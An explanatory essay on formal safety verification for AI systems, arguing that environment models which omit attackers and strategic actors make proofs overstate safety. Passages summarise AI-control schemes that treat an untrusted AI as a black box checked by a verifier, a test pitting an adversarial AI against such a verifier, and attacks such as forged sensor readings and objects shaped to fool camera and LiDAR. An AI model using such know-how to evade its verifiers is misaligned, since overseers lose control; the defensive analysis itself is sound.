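# Safety proofs for AI systems that leave attackers and rivals out of the environment model

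## What does it mean to prove an AI system safe in a model of its environment?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, programmers use it to find bugs and security holes, and some researchers want to extend it to systems that contain artificial intelligence. Such a proof also has to account for the system's surroundings. Whether a car's automatic brakes are safe, for example, depends on the road and the other cars, so whoever writes the proof must describe those mathematically too. This description, called the environment model, is always simpler than the world, and whether the proof's conclusion holds in the real world depends a good deal on who the modeller has left out.

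*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a procedure in which a verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have, and returns yes or no. With a "no", the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, which is a run of events in which the system breaks the property. Some tools attach a certificate to a "yes" so that other people can check the proof. A "yes" means that S satisfies Φ in E, but it doesn't show whether S would still satisfy Φ if events that E omits occurred.

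For example, an AI controller might operate the barriers at a railway level crossing. The controller is a neural network whose training rewarded short waits for road traffic. A sensor 1,200 metres up the line reports each train, no train runs faster than 40 metres per second, and the barriers take 10 seconds to come down. S is the controller and its barriers, E is the track, the trains and the sensor, and Φ is the requirement that the barriers be down whenever a train is on the crossing. A train takes at least 30 seconds to get from the sensor to the road, so any controller that always orders the barriers down within 20 seconds of the sensor's report satisfies Φ. A verifier can establish whether this controller always does so.

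### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research programmes that aim to produce proofs of this sort for far more capable systems. The scheme has three parts. The world model is the paper's term for the environment model, the safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model. The AI itself can stay a black box, so long as the verifier can establish that it meets the specification.

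A safety proof includes a world model because most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes. Proving that "no train meets an open barrier" requires a model of trains, whereas "the command follows the sensor's report within 20 seconds" concerns only the controller's inputs and outputs, so one can verify it without such a model.

In the formal version of the framework, a policy π chooses the AI's next action from the history of what it has observed and done. The world model is a function

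m : States × Actions → sets of probability distributions over (Observations × States).

For each state of the world and each action of the AI, the environment model m gives a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation and the world's next state. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) of AI policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a train meets an open barrier. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a range that people have agreed to accept.

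The specification and the verifier both take m as given, and no term in the definition measures how far m is from the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a separate condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, and should err on the side of including too much where feasible. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a verified policy satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Using this bound requires a value for ε, which is easier to obtain for a relay than for a person who is looking for the model's mistakes.

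Some subjects can be modelled better than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from level 0, where assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, to level 5, where there is no world model and the specification has to hold in every possible world. The levels in between include black-box simulators and models that human experts have audited. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to do much of the modelling.

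### Probability, nondeterminism and over-approximation

The phrase "sets of probability distributions" combines two ways of describing surroundings that nobody can predict exactly.

A probabilistic environment model gives each move of the surroundings a fixed probability. Suppose the sensor at the crossing misses one train in 100,000. If a hundred trains pass each day, the verifier can calculate that one will go unreported about every three years, and people can argue about whether that is good enough. The standard tool is the Markov decision process, which *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes as a model of one agent acting against a stochastic environment. For settings where several parties make choices, the same overview describes stochastic games, in which chance and the players' choices together determine what happens next.

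A nondeterministic environment model lists the moves the surroundings may make, without probabilities, and the system must be safe for every one of them. In the crossing example, trains may travel at any speed up to 40 metres per second, and the proof covers all of those speeds. Under the framework, world models should handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where one can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot.

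An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real surroundings can show, and perhaps more. This kind of error is normally harmless. If the fastest train on the line really does 35 metres per second, the proof for 40 still holds, and the only drawback is a few seconds of needless waiting. But Seshia and colleagues note that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, a purely nondeterministic model is likely to yield so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. If every other car may swerve at any moment, some crash is always possible, whatever the self-driving car does. Traffic modellers therefore tend to go back to probabilities.

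That retreat has a consequence for attackers. Safety for every move on a list is logically the same thing as safety against an opponent who picks the worst move on the list deliberately. A nondeterministic model can therefore cover an attacker without mentioning one, provided the attacker's moves are on the list. A model that gives each move a fixed probability offers no such cover, because an attacker does not draw moves at random. (Whether one can list an attacker's moves generously and still have a provable system is a matter of dispute.)

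### Faults, attackers and strategic actors

Three things can go wrong at the crossing that the proof does not allow for. The first is a fault, such as a corroded sensor contact that leaves a train unreported. Whether a fault happens does not depend on its consequences, and over enough years faults occur at a measurable rate.

Somebody may also cut the sensor's cable just before the evening express, or feed the controller a recording of the "line clear" signal. This person is an attacker, a party that chooses its actions to make the system fail or misbehave. Security engineers describe the attackers they assume in a threat model, which states what those attackers want and what they can see and do. A threat model for the crossing might assume a vandal with bolt cutters and no access to the signalling network.

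Or a train company discovers that nobody checks speeds on this stretch and starts running late trains at 48 metres per second to make up time. These trains reach the road 25 seconds after passing the sensor. If the controller uses its full 20 seconds, the barriers are open or still closing for the first five seconds that a train may be there. Although the company intends no harm, it is a strategic actor, meaning a party that pursues its own interest and adapts to the system around it.

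Computer scientists who work on networks with many owners have long had to decide which kinds of behaviour their models should cover. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup service whose members store one another's files. It sorts members into three types: altruistic ones, who follow the protocol; rational ones, who depart from it if and only if they gain by doing so; and Byzantine ones, who may do anything. Broken and malicious machines both count as Byzantine, since a guarantee against arbitrary behaviour covers either. With n members, the guarantee holds only while at most (n − 2)/3 of them are Byzantine, and the designers justify that limit partly by having a trusted authority decide who may join. No such limit is plausible for selfishness, because every member might gain by cheating, so the protocol has to work even if every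 member who is not Byzantine is rational.

Assuming self-interest instead of malice leaves the designer with less to defend against. As *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) observes, the designer then need not defend against people who would pay money merely to cause chaos. The distinction between malfunction and malice, which the 2005 scheme does not draw, also matters for a safety proof, because an engineer can estimate how often machines break and put that figure into a probabilistic E but has no comparable figure for malice.

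Aiyer and colleagues also argued that testing a protocol against the attacks its creator has thought of is insufficient, because participants can devise arbitrarily subtle tactics. They held that the protocol should provably meet its goals against every strategy within a stated adversary model. Safety proofs therefore don't inherently exclude attackers.

### Where hostile parties appear in the framework

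Dalrymple and colleagues warn that AI systems will often operate in adversarial settings, where people or other AIs actively try to break the safety measures, and that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. This is part of their case against relying on tests. They make a similar point about strategic behaviour. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, one may infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that inference no longer holds if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

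Both points are sound, and they apply to world models as much as to tests. A traffic model fitted to the same million miles contains the same polite drivers, so a proof relative to that model stops applying to real traffic when the test result does.

The paper proposes modelling people nondeterministically. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each human, and the verifier must validate the specification for every combination. The paper's reason is that a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable may be impossible to build, whereas a set of possible behaviours can stay readable. The same method would also work against hostility, provided the modeller includes a saboteur's behaviour in the set.

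The paper's eight examples, most of them only a few lines long, show how differently that can turn out.

| Example | Contents of the world model | Where a hostile party appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating code between languages | Constraints on program inputs; threat models | In the world model |
| Self-driving car | Car components, other agents, road, weather, human preferences | Nowhere |
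| Household robot | Home layouts, tasks, limits on the robot | Nowhere |
| Medical diagnosis | The human body and environmental factors | Nowhere |
| Running a data centre | Tenant isolation, resource allocation, secured hardware | In the specification, as attempted breaches |
| Rewriting old software for cyber defence | The intended function of the old code | In the problem statement, as cyberattacks |
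| Screening orders for DNA and similar molecules | How molecular structure relates to disease | Implicitly, in the harmful uses the specification rules out |
| Stabilising the climate | Climate dynamics under interventions | Nowhere |

The code-translation entry is a good example of how to include attackers in a safety proof. Its world model includes "what the attacker can/cannot do", so a proof that the translated program lacks certain vulnerabilities holds against an attacker with those abilities and limits.

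The self-driving entry is much longer and in most respects more thorough. It lists the other components of the car, the agents and objects in each scenario with models of their behaviour, the physical layout, the time of day, the weather, and human beings with their preferences and objectives, but it names no attacker. The framework allows one of the agents to be hostile. However, these models are expected to be stochastic and partly learned from data, and a behaviour model learned from ordinary traffic will assign a probability close to zero to a deliberate attempt to cause a crash. The car does have monitors that check, while it drives, whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if the assumptions fail. These protect against attacks that disturb something the monitors measure.

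In the data-centre example, the attacker appears in the specification, which requires protection against attempted breaches, while the world model describes isolation between tenants and cryptographically secured hardware. This gives less protection than it appears to, because even if the specification forbids every breach, the verifier can only look for breaches among the events that the world model contains. If E includes no way for a tenant to escape isolation, the proof succeeds for that reason alone. The DNA example has a similar gap. Its world model relates molecules to disease but leaves out customers, so it can't represent one who orders a dangerous sequence in innocent-looking pieces.

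These sketches are too short to infer a policy from. Still, the only explicit threat model appears in a software task, and people in software routinely write threat models.

### Distrust of the AI and distrust of the world

Research on guaranteed safety focuses mostly on the risk that the AI itself is untrustworthy, which makes it easy to miss that attackers and rivals are left out of the environment model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposed a "gatekeeper" in which powerful black-box systems search for proofs and a simple, verified program checks them. The checker's verdict holds however untrustworthy the searcher is, but the guarantee still depends on the mathematical models, which teams of humans must audit. Dalrymple wanted the guarantee to cover an infinite family of plausible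 starting conditions. Considering only plausible conditions is sensible for weather and demand, but an attacker has every reason to look for conditions that were excluded as implausible.

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) tested a verifier against a hostile AI, but only against random errors about the world. In its system, an AI proposes sequences of actions and the verifier screens them before execution. One test replaced the AI with an adversary that had full knowledge of the verifier, the dynamics and the fallback, and that planned afresh at every decision. The adversary drove up costs but caused no safety violations. Another test added uniform random noise, within fixed bounds, to the verifier's estimate of the next state, and again no violations followed. That test did not cover errors chosen by an attacker. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026),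 a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends tests in which attackers target what a safety model observes and what it assumes about dynamics, constraints and its own uncertainty.

At the level crossing, a gatekeeper could make the controller's motives irrelevant. Whatever the neural network's aims, the barriers will be down within 30 seconds of the sensor's report, because the verifier blocks any command that would lower them later. This safeguard fails if somebody cuts the cable.

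Some work in the same family does include attackers in the environment. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call for a "security mindset" and for designs that stay safe against hostile artificial general intelligences, which they expect to find and exploit any vulnerability that a proof has not excluded. ARIA's programme has also moved towards accounting for attackers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading candidate for a demonstration. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann made cybersecurity the initial focus and set the goal of verified artefacts that survive "adversarial pressure". Nobody can specify a firewall without considering attackers, but it is much easier to leave them out when specifying a grid controller or a supply-chain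 planner, both of which remain among the programme's intended applications.

For systems like these, the verifier may work perfectly and the certificate may pass every check, even though the environment model E includes storms, breakdowns and ordinary customers but nobody who gains from the system's failure or from bending its rules. How much assurance of safety does a valid proof give in that case?

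## How does leaving out an attacker make a system look safer than it is?

Leaving an attacker out of the environment model E lowers the failure probability that the verifier computes, sometimes to zero, without changing the system.

### Helpful, random and hostile environments

Suppose the railway at the level crossing has two tracks, and the controller loses one of the two reports whenever two trains pass their sensors within a second of each other. The barriers then go up too early. How often this happens depends on how the trains are timed. It never happens if a careful signaller keeps them well apart, and it might happen once in ten years if they run independently of each other. A saboteur in the signal box can cause it within a day by making two trains pass their sensors together.

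The same ordering holds for any fixed system. Let a strategy σ be a rule by which the surroundings pick their next move from what has happened so far, and let P^σ(fail) be the probability that the system fails when they follow that rule. Then

min_σ P^σ(fail) ≤ P^random(fail) ≤ max_σ P^σ(fail).

The most helpful environment gives the minimum, and the most hostile one gives the maximum. Random behaviour falls between them because choosing moves at random is one of the possible strategies. The comparison requires all three environments to have the same moves available, which is easy to overlook.

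A guarantee against the most hostile environment therefore carries over to the other two. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) relies on the rule that if the worst case over all the given strategies meets the threshold, every one of them does. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) similarly notes that a lower bound on worst-case performance is also a lower bound on expected performance. The reverse does not hold, because a failure probability computed for random surroundings is only a lower bound on the worst-case probability, which could be as high as 1.

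Even in a tiny model, the probability of meeting a requirement can depend heavily on whether the environment is assumed to be hostile. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) has an example that meets its requirement with probability 1 if a cooperative environment sets the unknown probabilities, and 0.5 if an antagonistic one does. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022), a trained policy moves among five numbered states and never reaches state 2. An attacker is then allowed to shift the policy's reading of its own position by at most 1. The attacker needs to do this only in state 1, where the policy now reads "2" and takes an action it would not otherwise take there. The probability of reaching state 2 rises from 0 to 1, although the policy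 and the physical part of the model stay the same.

The worst case also depends on what the attacker can see. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models in which the modeller knows only a set of possible values for each probability, and an imaginary adversary called nature picks the worst ones. It points out that the result can depend on whether nature observes the system's last action before picking. Say a robot has to leave a building by one of two doors. Nature can set the probability that the left door is blocked anywhere from 10% to 90%, and the right door is blocked whenever the left one is not. If nature sees which door the robot has chosen, the robot gets stuck 90% of the time. If nature has to decide first, a robot that tosses a coin gets stuck only half the time. So a claim that a system is safe in the worst case is incomplete without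 a threat model that states what the attacker can observe.

### Why a list of moves already covers an attacker

A nondeterministic model requires the system to be safe for every listed move, so it already covers an attacker who has only those moves. Knowing more about the controller or choosing moves at random doesn't help the attacker, because every possible outcome is safe. At the crossing, the proof holds even for a driver who is trying to hit a car, as long as the train keeps to 40 metres per second.

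Modellers sometimes get this protection without intending to. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes a verification tool, mentions that nondeterminism can model interaction with an adversarial environment. In its example, which has no attacker, several processes use coin flips to reach agreement. The order in which they take turns is unknown, so the model allows every order. A proof in this model therefore also covers a saboteur who controls the schedule, even though the modeller only meant to represent uncertainty about it.

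Whether a safety proof covers attackers depends on which part of the model is nondeterministic. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* defines verification as showing that a requirement holds under every strategy, "regardless of any adversarial behaviour". In the typical robot model it describes, however, the strategies are the robot's own choices of action, while the behaviour of people, noisy sensors and faulty hardware is modelled with fixed probabilities. A proof for all strategies in that model therefore covers any action the robot might choose, but doesn't account for what a hostile bystander might do.

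### How hostility drops out of a model

A proof can make a system look safer than it is by assigning a probability to an opponent's choice. Assuming that the crossing's sensor misses one train in 100,000 is fair if the cause is corrosion, but someone with a jammer can choose which train it misses. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an extreme example. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work, and carries out the third. The attacks ranked most likely then have zero probability, and any other ranking would also be wrong because the attacker would again choose the one in the middle.

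A constraint can also rule out an attacker's move altogether. Some constraints are necessary, because no controller can be safe if obstacles may appear directly in front of a moving car. Others only record a rule or a habit. For example, assuming that trains obey the speed limit on the railway line excludes both a saboteur and a train company that speeds because it is running late. A verifier discards every run that breaks a constraint of either kind.

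Missing channels are harder to notice, because nothing in the model looks wrong. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe that formal models of vehicles and similar machines typically use the same variable for a physical quantity and the sensor's reading of it. A forged reading can't occur in such a model. They gave the reading its own variable, which makes no difference as long as the model sets it equal to the true value. When they removed that equality for a car's speed sensor, the previously safe controller was no longer provably safe.

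The reason is visible in the controller's rule. It permits acceleration only if

2Bd > v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT),

where d is the distance to an obstacle, v the speed, A the acceleration, B the braking rate and T the time between decisions. Take a car doing 20 metres per second, 60 metres from the obstacle, with A = 2, B = 5 and T = 1. The left side is 600 and the right side 694, so the car must brake. If someone forges a speed of zero, the right side falls to 14 and the car may accelerate. A second later it is doing 22 metres per second, has 39 metres left and needs 48 to stop. Xiang and colleagues restored the guarantee by fitting three speed sensors and a vote among them, which works so long as the attacker controls no more than one.

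A proof can also leave out a channel in the hardware. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it keeps information confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that small differences in a processor's execution time, which the proof had not covered, can reveal secrets.

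A modeller may also assume that the other parties will keep behaving as they did in the past, as when a traffic model is fitted to a test period in which drivers were polite.

Finally, the environment model may rule out the situations in which the system could fail. If E lets trains onto the line only when the barriers are down, every controller passes. This can happen by accident when a reasonable assumption about the surroundings refers to a situation the controller itself has created.

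### How large the error can be

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose one input in a million makes a system fail, and the system receives 1,000 inputs. If the inputs arrive at random, the risk of failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that an attacker knows such an input and can supply it, the risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. Making the bad inputs ten times rarer would lower the risk only to 5.0%, unless they also became harder to find.

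Someone looking for rare failures often has little trouble finding them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell apart the points of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space. It made no errors on 20 million random points. They then found mistakes by taking ordinary points and moving each one step by step along its sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error. The mean distance from a point to the nearest mistake was 0.18 on a sphere of radius 1, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The effect depends on the number of dimensions, and with fewer than 100 the same search found no mistakes.

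For linear classifiers, one can calculate the distance to the nearest error exactly from the error rate under random disturbances. In an example from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), the random disturbances have a length of about 5.54 and cause a mistake 1% of the time. The nearest mistake is then only 0.23 away, less than a twentieth of that length. A proof that covers every input rules out such errors, but a proof that random inputs cause failure less than once in a million still leaves many for an attacker to find.

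Leaving out an attacker can be even more misleading when a system relies on redundancy. Engineers often reach very low failure rates by duplicating a part. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the usual rule that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. They suggest it might apply to a car's different sensors. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses would then fail together once in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that disables both, the total failure rate is about 100 times higher. With sensors ten times as reliable, the rate calculated without the attack would fall a hundredfold, to one in 100 million, but the real rate would fall by only about 1%.

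Self-driving cars combine several sensors, and people have regarded the combination as a defence against attacks, assuming that nobody can fool all the sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that fools cameras and laser scanners together. The researchers altered the shape of a traffic cone so that driving software could not detect it with either sensor, though to a human driver it looked only a little worn. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo system hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. In a miniature physical set-up, the object escaped both sensors at 85 to 90% of positions. The attack assumed full knowledge of the detection software, and the experiments do not show how often such attacks will occur on real roads. But multiplying the sensors' separate failure rates gives the chance that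 both fail together only if the failures are independent, and they are not independent when one object can fool both sensors.

A model without opponents can also lead a designer to choose the worse system. Suppose a self-driving car can follow one of two rules at a junction, "go" or "wait". Against random traffic, "go" fails 0.1% of the time and "wait" fails 0.2% of the time, so the designer picks "go". But an opponent who wants a collision can make "go" fail every time, while "wait" still fails 0.2% of the time. "Wait" is therefore the better rule if such opponents appear at more than about one junction in 1,000.

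Brown and Cox work through an example with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender has enough money to cut that toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for both. An analyst who goes by the stated probabilities expects B and advises spending all the money on defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and tries A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the money saves 576,000. If the attacker can't learn much in advance, the analyst's original advice is correct.

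Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast in a more general model of defending many sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate spending where it does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread the money to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Optimisation can cause the same mistake even when no one compares designs. Gilmer and colleagues started a simple network at settings that produced no errors, then trained it further. Its average loss fell, as intended, but its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors.

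Researchers disagree about whether attackers call for different mathematics. Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who held that all probabilities, for attacks as much as for earthquakes, depend on what the analyst knows. Rios and Rios Insua also describe the dispute, which covers methods such as event trees (diagrams that assign a probability to each branch of a possible course of events). Ezell and colleagues are partly right, because the 5% chance of an informed attacker is a probability about a hostile person, and without such a number nobody could compare the risk of sabotage with the risk of corrosion. Brown and Cox also accept modelling the attacker, as long as the model includes what the attacker may learn before acting. The mistake is to measure how often a move occurred when nobody was choosing it and then apply that frequency to an attacker who chooses it deliberately.

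### Does the bound for an imperfect model help?

The guaranteed-safe AI framework allows for errors in the world model through its bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the probability of error per step and n is the number of steps. If ε is one in a million and n is 1,000, a verified policy satisfies its specification with probability at least 99.9%. An attack left out of the model is another kind of model error, so perhaps the bound already accounts for it.

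Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened before, the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε. Then the chance that it stays right for n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n, and the proof applies for as long as it stays right. This argument does not assume that errors are accidental or independent, so the guarantee holds mathematically for attacked runs if the bound ε also holds for them.

The difficulty is obtaining ε. An operator who has seen the model make no mistakes in three million steps can conclude, by a standard statistical rule, that ε is below one in a million with 95% confidence, provided future steps resemble past ones. If nobody attacked the system during those steps, the operator has measured how often the model goes wrong by itself. But an attacker makes it go wrong at a moment they choose. If they are sure to succeed, ε for that moment is 1 and the bound falls to zero.

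The two risks are better kept separate. Let q be the probability that a run is attacked and ε₀ the error rate in unattacked runs. The specification then holds with probability at least (1 − q)(1 − ε₀)ⁿ. If q is 5%, this lower bound is 94.9% instead of 99.9%, which matches the 5.1% risk from the informed attacker.

Whether folding q into ε gives a useful bound depends on when the attack can come. If it is equally likely at any of the 1,000 steps, ε rises to about 5 in 100,000 and the bound is still close to 95%. If it can come only at one known step, say when the evening express passes, ε for that step is 5%. The formula uses a single ε that has to hold for every step, so the bound becomes 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. This bound is still valid, but it is far too low to be useful, because the system is safe about 95% of the time.

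None of this gives a value for q. A long record without attacks is some evidence that attacks are rare, but q may rise once the system controls something worth attacking.

### A faulty controller that passed its proof

A model can also be too favourable in a proof without probabilities, even though the verifier checks every run. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two modelling errors that can cause this for an automated-driving safety controller. Neither involves an attacker.

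The model is a loop with four steps. The environment places an obstacle at position x_c. A black-box planner requests an acceleration. The safety controller either passes the request on or replaces it with hard braking. The car then moves for at most T seconds, and the loop repeats. The car's position x must never exceed x_c. In this logic, modellers write assumptions as tests. The obstacle position x_c can take any value, but the proof doesn't have to cover runs where that value fails the test.

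Under the test for obstacles, an obstacle must be far enough away for the car to stop, so x_c − x ≥ v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b its braking rate. The controller allows a request if the car would not pass the obstacle within T seconds even at full acceleration. The controller is faulty because the car may end those T seconds just short of the obstacle and going too fast to stop. The theorem prover KeYmaera X still accepted a proof that the car meets the requirement.

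Selvaraj and colleagues give an example in which the car stands still, one metre from an obstacle, with T = 1 second, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a braking rate b of 3. At full acceleration the car would cover exactly one metre in that second, so the controller approves a requested acceleration of 1.8. A second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 0.54 metres to stop at braking rate b, but only 0.1 metres remain. In the model, the loop then starts again, and the environment has to put the obstacle somewhere that passes the test, at least 1.44 metres from the car's starting point. Any run in which the obstacle stays where it was fails the test, and the proof excludes it. In the extreme case, the controller never brakes and the environment always moves the obstacle out of the car's way.

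The remedy concerns the loop invariant, a statement that must be true at the start and remain true after each pass through the loop. The faulty proof used the invariant x ≤ x_c, which is simply the requirement. Theorem 1 adds a condition to it. The modeller names a relation R that contains the moves the environment must always be free to make, which here means leaving the obstacle in place or moving it further away. Writing ζ for the invariant, s for the state of the car, and e and e₁ for the environment's present and next moves, the condition is

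for all s, e and e₁: if ζ(s, e) and R(e, e₁), then the environment can choose e₁.

If this condition holds and every pass through the loop preserves the invariant, the proof can't depend on the environment giving way. The invariant x ≤ x_c fails the condition because it is true even of a car travelling fast 0.1 metres from an obstacle. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2b(x_c − x), satisfies it. This one means that the car can still stop before the obstacle. The faulty controller does not preserve the stronger invariant, so the proof now fails, as it should. The corrected controller adds the distance the car would need to stop after the T seconds. In the example, it requires 1.67 metres instead of 1, so it brakes, and the proof succeeds.

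The other error makes the controller irrelevant to the proof. The controller has the same fault as before, but the model now also assumes that the planner never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one period than its braking distance. Because obstacles are always at least that far away, the car can't pass one whatever the controller does, and KeYmaera X accepts the proof. Selvaraj and colleagues showed that the invariant still holds when the controller is deleted from the model.

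Theorem 2 prevents this by requiring at least one state in which the invariant holds, a choice by the environment and the planner that breaks it, and a movement of the car that fails to restore it. Only the controller can keep such a run safe, so a valid proof has to depend on the controller. But the theorem requires only one such run, so the controller may still face far fewer difficulties in the model than on the road.

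In the most extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another and no runs remain. Every requirement then holds, and the proof is vacuous. Hardware engineers have methods for detecting vacuous results, which they define somewhat more broadly. Purandare and Somenzi (2002) say a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be changed arbitrarily without affecting the outcome, which often points to a fault in the model, its environment or the formula. Current tools include such checks. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the manual for a commercial verification tool, gives an example in which a rule assumes that account zero has a balance of zero, but the program rejects every query about account zero. No run satisfies the assumption, so the rule passes regardless of what the program does. Checking that at least one run exists would not have exposed the car's idle controller,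 because that model has plenty of runs and all of them are easy.

Monitoring the assumptions while the car drives would not be enough either. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that a monitor would raise the alarm too late with the controller that looks only T seconds ahead. The assumption about stopping distance first fails when the car is already too close to the obstacle and moving too fast.

A proof can pass all these checks and still leave out an attacker. Even the corrected model assumes that every obstacle appears far enough away for the car to stop, so it leaves out an attacker who pushes a shopping trolley into the road at the last moment. It also uses x_c for both the obstacle's position and the position the car's perception software reports, so no one in the model can forge a reading.

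## Why are safety and security analysed separately, and is the separation defensible?

Engineers usually divide protection from harm into safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with people who cause harm deliberately. At the level crossing, a safety engineer would work out how often the sensor corrodes, while a security engineer would worry about the person with bolt cutters. So an analyst who leaves attackers out may just be following the custom of the field and expecting somebody else to deal with them. The custom is older than AI and can be traced through the rules of several industries.

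### Nuclear power

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how much danger reactor accidents posed to the public. The commission's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Commercial reactors of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so the team could not calculate a rate from past meltdowns. Instead it drew event trees and fault trees (diagrams that trace the failure of a system back to failures of its parts) and filled in failure rates for pumps, valves and human operators. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for 100 reactors.

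Many people had asked the team to examine sabotage. The team wrote in the main report's section on the study's limitations that it could not cover sabotage completely because it had found "no convincing way" to estimate the probability of sabotage against any target. It also thought a saboteur would have difficulty causing an accident with large public consequences.

One question in the executive summary is how anyone can know that the study covered all accidents. The answer mentions earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, and concludes that the team is unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. It doesn't mention sabotage, so someone who read only that answer would have taken the 1 in 20,000 figure to include sabotage. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC's short history of the project, recounts that the Commission disavowed the executive summary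 after heavy criticism, which concerned much more than sabotage.

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear plants. One is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death. The policy statement leaves out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. It nevertheless describes them as very low, a claim that is hard to support without a way to measure them.

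In January 1986, Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues, working for the NRC at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, published estimates of how often sabotage and tampering would melt a reactor core. They used the estimates to rank alternative designs and operating practices. Ranking needs less accuracy than a safety goal does. If all the sabotage frequencies were ten times too high, the designs would still rank in the same order by sabotage risk, but the comparison between sabotage and ordinary accidents would be wrong.

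The NRC deals with attackers mainly through a separate "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to repel. Plant operators have pressed their own views on this description.

### Aviation

The US safety rule for systems on large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires failures with worse effects to be less likely. For a catastrophic failure, which normally means several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, the usual limit is about one per billion flight hours. The rule also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

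The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to comply in its guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers have to consider external events such as icing, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but the definition of "external event" excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

Without that exclusion, the rule would be quite strict about attacks. The guidance counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If an attacker disabled three flight computers with the same malicious message, that would count as one failure, and the manufacturer would have to show that it isn't catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

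The FAA gives up on probabilities for failures of emergency escape equipment as well as for attackers. The circumstances of an evacuation vary so much that nobody can calculate how likely a given failure of the equipment is to matter. The FAA therefore exempts the equipment from the probability requirement and demands particular design features or reliability tests instead. A regulator can likewise demand design features or tests that address attackers, without requiring a probability.

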